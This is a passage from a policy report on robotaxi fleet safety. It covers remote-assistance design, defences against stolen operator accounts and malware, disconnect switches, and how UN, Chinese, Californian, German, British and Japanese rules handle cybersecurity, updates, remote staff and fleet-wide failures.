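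A rate limit can also apply to the advice that remote agents give vehicles. A person needs several seconds to understand a scene, so the backend could refuse more than, say, three answers a minute from one account. A program using a stolen account could then do no more damage than a dishonest employee. The limit would have to rise during a blackout, when agents answer many simple questions.

The American companies emphasise onboard rejection more than any other defence. Interiano, an Aurora executive, told Markey that the company's trucks do not allow remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, so neither staff nor outsiders can drive one remotely. This removes the most dangerous command, but false advice remains a risk when the ADS asks for a fact it cannot check.

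A stricter design would let the channel only reduce the car's speed. The car would obey the lower of two limits:

v = min(v_ADS, v_remote)

Here v_ADS is the speed the car's own software chooses and v_remote is the limit the supervisor sends. A thief who sends a limit of 200 km/h has no effect on the car, but he can stop it by sending zero. He could still block streets by stopping cars, and a hard stop on a freeway could cause a collision, so the car should choose how firmly to brake and move to the shoulder if it can. Lifting the limit also needs more protection than imposing it, because lifting it lets the car move again.

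A supervisor who could only slow or stop a car could not help one that was stuck. Somebody would have to drive out to each stuck car, which would be slow and expensive in a city where cars need help several times a day. A sensible compromise is to keep the slow-or-stop channel open at all times and put everything else on a separate system that opens only when a stationary car sends a request for help. Tesla and Waymo already restrict their strongest tools to cars that are stopped or nearly stopped.

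The effect of a lost link depends heavily on how long the car waits before pulling over. Suppose that each of 1,200 cars loses contact for more than 10 seconds once every 10 hours, and for more than two minutes once every 500 hours. If the cars pull over after 10 seconds, the fleet makes 120 needless stops an hour. If they wait two minutes, it makes between two and three. But in those two minutes, a car moving at 50 km/h travels about 1.7 kilometres while nobody can stop it.

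The companies have different rules for what a car does when it loses its connection. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection while receiving help, and Nuro's come to a safe state after a total loss of contact. Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Zoox's system can operate fully without a connection to its remote staff. Someone who wants to block a street can do it more easily with a jammer if the cars stop quickly after losing contact.

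All six limits depend at least partly on software. An attacker who can install a malicious update could remove them, which is the best argument for a defence that software cannot switch off.

### A switch that disconnects the vehicle

Consumer Watchdog proposed such a defence in 2019 for ordinary cars with human drivers. Every connected car would have a physical switch, costing about 50 cents, that let the driver disconnect the car from the internet and other wide-area networks. The group developed the idea from anonymous interviews with 20 engineers in the car and software industries. Hackaday (2019), a technology site, similarly argued that a car does not need the internet to provide transport, so the owner would lose mainly extras such as streaming radio.

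The switch would work well against an attacker who has to send commands while the car is moving. It would also protect old cars whose makers have stopped repairing their software. But Hackaday's claim that it would make remote attacks impossible goes too far, because *Kill Switch* itself warns that malware could reach a car from the driver's phone.

Consumer Watchdog expected a disconnect switch to be most useful after an attack. It argued that checking that hundreds of millions of connected cars were safe could take months, whereas drivers with a switch could disconnect their cars and return to the road at once. This does not fit its own scenario very well, because most of the exposed cars in it already carry malware, which may start at a set time. Disconnecting an infected car would block further commands but leave the malware in place, so only cars that had escaped infection or been cleaned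 by a mechanic would be safe to drive.

Disconnecting a car also leaves it with any fault that a remote update would have repaired. Updates do not always work, however. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company's recall and software update of December 2025, according to School Bus Fleet. Consumer Watchdog replies that critical software should work before it leaves the factory, and that a mechanic should supervise any later changes. No maker can find every fault in advance, but supervision by a mechanic suits robotaxis better than private cars, because robotaxis regularly return to a depot where staff could install updates by cable. A repair might then take a day longer to reach the fleet.

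Supervision and emergency help are harder to replace. The NTSB reported that a remote agent called the emergency services after the Santa Monica collision. With the connection off, the agent might not have known about the collision. The company also couldn't send a disconnected car notice of a closed road or a command to stop. Nobody would be there to press the switch in a car without passengers, and a passenger could press it as a prank or to hide from the company.

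A robotaxi could still have a switch for police, field staff and passengers, as long as pressing it also made the car find a safe place and stop. The stopping system would have to be separate from the main driving computer, or malware there could block the command. The switch would give an empty moving car little protection. But after an attack, crews could use it to isolate each stopped car before inspecting it, without relying on software the attacker might have changed.

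Consumer Watchdog's preferred long-term solution is an air gap, meaning no electronic connection between the parts of a car that use the mobile network and those that control its movement. It estimates that such cars would take four to five years to reach showrooms and about 18 years to make up half the vehicles on the road. A robotaxi cannot have a complete air gap, because its driving computer has to receive destinations from the backend. The nearest equivalent is a gateway that passes destinations and stop orders but no software, with software updates installed only by cable at the depot.

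## What laws and standards require

No country seems to require a gateway that strict. Most laws on automated vehicles leave such choices to the manufacturer, subject to checks on how it manages the risks. The main rules are also new. California adopted its current rules in April 2026, the United Nations (UN) adopted its first regulation on automated driving systems in June, and China issued a mandatory standard in July.

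### Protecting cars from attack

UN Regulation No. 155 is the most important cybersecurity law for cars. The European Union has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Japan applies it too. It does not apply in the United States, which never joined the 1958 agreement on UN vehicle approvals.

The current text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to pass two checks. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), a compliance-checking guide from Italy's Ministry of Infrastructure and Sustainable Mobility, describes them in order. First, an authority audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, meaning its procedures for finding, rating and reducing risks and for responding to attacks on cars already sold. If the procedures are adequate, the manufacturer receives a certificate for up to three years. Then, before approving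 each vehicle type, the authority checks how the manufacturer applied its procedures and tests some of the defences.

Most manufacturers base their procedures on ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary engineering standard from 2021, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. Following the standard helps a company through the audit, but the company still needs the certificate and the approval. The standard's central tool is the threat analysis and risk assessment. Manufacturers have to repeat it regularly, even after the cars are on the road, according to the certification company UL Solutions. Here is a simplified entry from such an assessment, with invented ratings.

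| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| What needs protection | The command that stops every car in the fleet |
| Possible harm | Cars stop on a freeway and others run into them |
| Route | An intruder takes over one employee's account |
| Impact | Severe, because people could die |
| Feasibility of the attack | Medium |
| Risk, from 1 to 5 | 4 |
| Treatment | A second employee has to approve the command |
| Feasibility after treatment | Low |
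| Remaining risk | 3 |

The company then decides whether it can accept a 3 and records its reasons. Another engineer might have rated the attack as easier or harder, and an auditor would have trouble proving either engineer wrong. The top impact rating covers any fatal injury, so an attack that could kill one person gets the same impact rating as one that could kill 200, unless the company adds its own measure of scale.

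Regulators have good reason to approve a company's process instead of relying on a fixed list of tests, because attackers change their methods faster than officials can rewrite the list. But a company with an approved process can still miss a serious flaw. In November 2024, researchers used one employee's account to reach almost every connected Subaru in Japan and North America, although the regulation already applied in Japan and its list of threats includes attacks through backend servers.

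The regulation also places its duties on the vehicle manufacturer, but a robotaxi may combine one company's car with another's driving system and a contractor's remote staff. In May 2026 a UN working group was discussing changes for vehicles that several companies build in stages, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules.

China's equivalent, GB 44495-2024, has covered applications for new vehicle types since July 1, 2026. It combines requirements for a management system with technical tests, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). That guide is unofficial, and its compiler used several language models and tells readers to consult the Chinese originals.

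California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to describe its cybersecurity when it applies for a testing permit. The state's definition of cybersecurity includes the backend and remote assistance, but the rules do not require anyone to test it by trying to break in.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against passenger vehicles that contain connectivity or automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia. As issued, it applies to software from model year 2027 and to connectivity hardware from model year 2030. The rule addresses the risk that a supplier could misuse its legitimate access, which Ruter examined in its Yutong buses. It does not protect against someone stealing an account at an American company.

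### Checking software updates

UN Regulation No. 156 applies the same approach to software updates. The manufacturer must have a certified system for managing updates, track the software in each vehicle type, and protect updates against tampering. If an update fails to install, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

That last duty would not have helped the owners whose Jeeps lost power in October 2025, because the update installed normally and the fault appeared afterwards. The regulation relies on the manufacturer's own checks before release to catch such faults, and it does not require a staged rollout. China's GB 44496-2024 also combines a management system with vehicle tests, and it took effect on the same dates as the cybersecurity standard.

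### Proving that the driving is safe

Governments adopted UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, on June 24, 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It covers cars, buses and trucks, according to the proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). New UN regulations usually take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one will probably not be binding before 2027. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is meant for countries that do not use UN approvals, such as the United States and China.

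Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the automated driving system, UN News (2026) reported. They will also have to present a safety case and report on cars in service. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said in March that the texts relied more on these requirements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

China's standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on July 1, 2027. It requires manufacturers to run simulation, field and road tests during development, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). A system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Inspectors review the manufacturer's safety file and then test its claims. The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles*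 (2026) adds that every system must have an override that deactivates it.

If the final text keeps the June draft's clause on lost communication and remote assistance, China will have the most direct national rule on the kind of failure that probably stopped the cars in Wuhan.

### Watching, answering or being available

Laws on remote staff differ most in whether they require someone to watch the cars. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor who can remotely switch off the ADS and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor has to act when the car signals a problem but does not have to watch it continuously. A separate German ordinance on remote driving took effect in December 2025, according to the industry data firm MarkLines. A remote driver, who controls the car from a desk, has to watch the road the whole time.

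The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act of May 2024 creates a licence for companies that operate cars with nobody on board responsible for the driving. The licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during a trip. Parliament left the details to later regulations. As of 2025, the government planned to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

Since April 2023, Japan has required a designated supervisor, either in the car or at a remote monitoring post. A remote supervisor must check that the monitoring equipment works and end the automated driving if it does not.

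In California, a company that tests driverless cars must explain how it decides how many remote assistants to have available, but the state sets no ratio of assistants to cars. Each assistant needs a driving licence and certification for every type of request. The company must also continuously monitor the car's condition and connection over a redundant network. Software can do this monitoring, so the rules don't require a person to watch the road.

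The California rules also require that an assistant be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there, whereas SAE's definition leaves unclear whether an assistant may order a stop. Of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned, only Motional had plainly said its assistants could stop and hold the car this way.

California sets stricter conditions for remote drivers than for remote assistants, including a permit, three years with a valid licence and a nearly clean driving record. Employers must also assess the risk of fatigue for remote drivers. The state doesn't require this for assistants, although a tired assistant could easily give a car the wrong answer about a school bus.

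Some Chinese cities set a minimum ratio of remote safety officers to cars. Shanghai's rules for tests and demonstrations require a company to have one officer for each car, or one for up to three cars if the authorities approve. Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, requires at least one for every three cars.

| Rule | Date | Continuous watching | Time limit | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, technical supervisor | In force since 2021 | No | To act without delay, with no figure | A supervisor must be available |
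| Germany, remote driving | In force since December 2025 | Yes | Not applicable | One driver per moving car |
| United Kingdom, licensed operator | Act passed in May 2024 | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |
| Japan, designated supervisor | In force since April 2023 | Of the monitoring equipment | To end the driving at once if the equipment fails | A supervisor in the car or at a remote post |
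| California, driverless testing | Adopted in April 2026 | Of the car's status and connection | 30 seconds to answer emergency services | The company decides |
| Shanghai, tests and demonstrations | In force since October 30, 2026 | Implied by the ratio | 15 minutes to send staff to a stranded car | One officer per car, or per three with approval |

The table omits UN Regulation No. 185 because its drafters left remote assistance and connectivity for later, according to a list published by GlobalAutoRegs. In November 2026 seven parties, including the European Union, China and the United States, proposed a second round of work, with final drafts due by January 2029. A UN rule on remote staff is therefore unlikely before then.

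### Emergency calls and orders in California

California's emergency duties for self-driving car companies took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Remote staff who know the car's situation must answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. A firefighter who uses the car's voice link must also get a reply within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can send an electronic message to close an area, and the company then has two minutes to order its cars to leave or avoid it.

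These details come from the testing rules. Paid services such as Waymo's run under companion deployment rules, but the California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, describes the 30-second limit and the area orders as duties for the industry in general.

During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, the new limits would have required Waymo to relay the city's first order to avoid the area about 20 minutes before the company actually suspended its service. But the two-minute limit covers only sending the order, and a car stuck in a queue might take much longer to leave. The 30-second limit does not apply to requests from the cars, so a car blocking a junction can legally be left waiting much longer for an answer than a dispatcher can.

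Police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours. Koopman said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, but that keeping count of its violations might be enough to motivate it.

The DMV's power to restrict a permit matters more. The agency can reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, and can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did in November when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

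### What companies must report about stopped cars

California's testing rules require a monthly report on "vehicle immobilizations". The state defines these as cases where a car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it away, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives on after a remote assistant replies does not seem to count, but the reporting form makes this unclear because it lists a command from a remote assistant as one way to clear the car.

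The definition would leave out most of what happened in the blackout, since nearly all of Waymo's stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves.

For each reportable stop, companies must give the place, time and duration, and state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. They must also report whether several of their cars were stuck within 50 metres of one another, which would identify a cluster at one junction. But if 100 cars stopped all over a city, as in Wuhan, an official would have to notice that the times in the separate entries matched.

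### The federal government in the United States

No federal rule sets standards for remote staff. On March 31, 2026, after his inquiry into seven companies, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. He accepts that remote assistants may be an important safeguard but argues that they can also create new risks without proper oversight.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would be the first federal statute on autonomous vehicle safety and would require NHTSA to write a new kind of safety standard, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The bill also contains cybersecurity requirements for manufacturers, F&I and Showroom (2026) reports. Its prospects are uncertain because a larger House bill did not include the Act, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026).

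Another proposal, the AV Safety Data Act of July 2025, would make companies report their mileage, collisions, injuries and encounters with the police. The Eno Center for Transportation's *2025 Autonomous Vehicles Federal Policy Wrapped* (2025) does not list remote interventions among the items to be reported.

On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project with an industry body linked to SAE to develop performance standards. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the project should not replace binding federal rules. The objection is reasonable, since a voluntary standard that arrives in 2029 would do little about the fleets companies are building now.

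### What China changed after Wuhan

China first used its existing powers. On April 14, 2026, two weeks after the stoppage, three ministries ordered a nationwide campaign of self-inspection and correction, according to the Hunan Provincial Government's *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026). They also told local governments to strengthen safety monitoring, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The Straits Times reported in July that a freeze on new licences had eased after an industry review ended in late June, and that Shenzhen had lowered its barriers to entry.

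The stoppage's influence on the permanent rules is unclear. The public comment period on the national safety standard closed on April 13, according to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), so the ministry had written its 62-page proposal before it could study what went wrong. Shanghai's requirement to send staff within 15 minutes would help passengers like those who waited for hours in Wuhan, but no published source links that requirement to the stoppage.

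A draft revision of the national traffic law would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations while the automated driving system is driving, unless the company proves that the system was not involved. It would also let the authorities order a company to suspend a risky system. Public comment closed in September 2026, and the revision has not become law.

Without a published cause, other regulators cannot judge whether any of these changes would have prevented the stoppage.

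### Should the law fix the number of supervisors?

A staffing ratio is easy to enforce, since an inspector can count the people and the cars. It also prevents a company from expanding its fleet without adding staff. But it can be expensive. At one officer for every three cars, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 people on duty, while Waymo reported about 70 for a fleet of that size. With five employees for each post, the company would need a staff of 5,000.

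That cost may be justified while a company is testing an immature system and wants people to catch errors the car misses. It is harder to justify for cars that signal when they need help, because the right number of staff depends on how often that happens. In the blackout illustration, 829 cars needed about 92 agents, or one for every nine cars. If the cars had needed help half as often, one agent for every 18 would have been enough. A single legal ratio would be too strict for some companies or too lax for others, and it would give companies little reason to build cars that need less help. Requiring companies to keep waiting times below a set limit in a simulated surge would avoid both problems, though compliance would take more work to check.

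### Should it limit latency?

A limit makes most sense for remote driving. The distance a car covers during one network round trip is its speed multiplied by the delay, so a regulator could cap that distance and let the permitted delay vary:

t_max = d_max / v

If the distance a car may travel during the delay were capped at 2 metres, the delay could be up to 0.45 seconds at 10 mph (16 km/h) but only 0.14 seconds at 50 km/h. The car would have to measure the delay itself and slow down or stop when it grew too long.

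A strict limit on latency would achieve little for remote assistance, because a stationary car can wait. California has a more suitable rule, which requires companies to disclose their average and maximum latency and describe the tests that show they can operate safely with those delays. The state should also ask how often long delays occur.

### Should companies publish their interventions?

Unless companies publish how often their cars request remote help, outsiders cannot tell how much a "driverless" service depends on people. The companies object that these figures are trade secrets or hard to compare. A more serious objection is that if newspapers ranked companies by requests per 1,000 miles, a developer could improve its ranking by making its cars request help less often, and some would then drive on when they should have waited. The request rate should therefore be published with other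 figures, such as how long the cars waited, how many answers from remote staff were wrong, and how many violations happened without a request.

Secrecy is a weak reason to keep data on interventions from regulators. California already lets companies submit a redacted version of their documents alongside the full one if they justify each redaction. The state could use the same procedure for intervention data and publish only fleet totals.

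### Failures that no rule tests

Most of these rules apply to one vehicle type or one company's procedures at a time, so a car can meet all of them and still belong to a fleet that fails badly.

| Failure | What the closest rule checks | What nobody has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of cars lose the backend | California asks what a car does when its link fails | Whether a whole fleet can clear the road |
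| Requests for help surge | California asks how the company sets its staffing | Waiting times in a simulated emergency |
| An assistant gives a wrong answer | California requires training and certification | The error rate on real or planted requests |
| The ADS makes an error without noticing | The UN and China require safety evidence for the ADS | How many such errors remote staff or monitors catch |
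| A thief uses a fleet-wide command | Regulation No. 155 requires a risk assessment | How many cars one stolen account can stop |
| A faulty update installs normally | Regulation No. 156 requires checks before release | Whether a staged rollout would catch the fault |

Regulators could begin with the easier tests. A city could place 30 calls to a company's emergency line in one evening, and a company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into its remote assistants' ordinary work. Disconnecting a whole fleet on public roads would be dangerous, so that test would have to combine a simulation with a few real cars.

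Compensation rules are not designed for a mass failure either. California requires companies testing automated cars to show they can pay $5 million in damages. If an attack killed 50 people, that would come to $100,000 per death, with nothing left for the injured.
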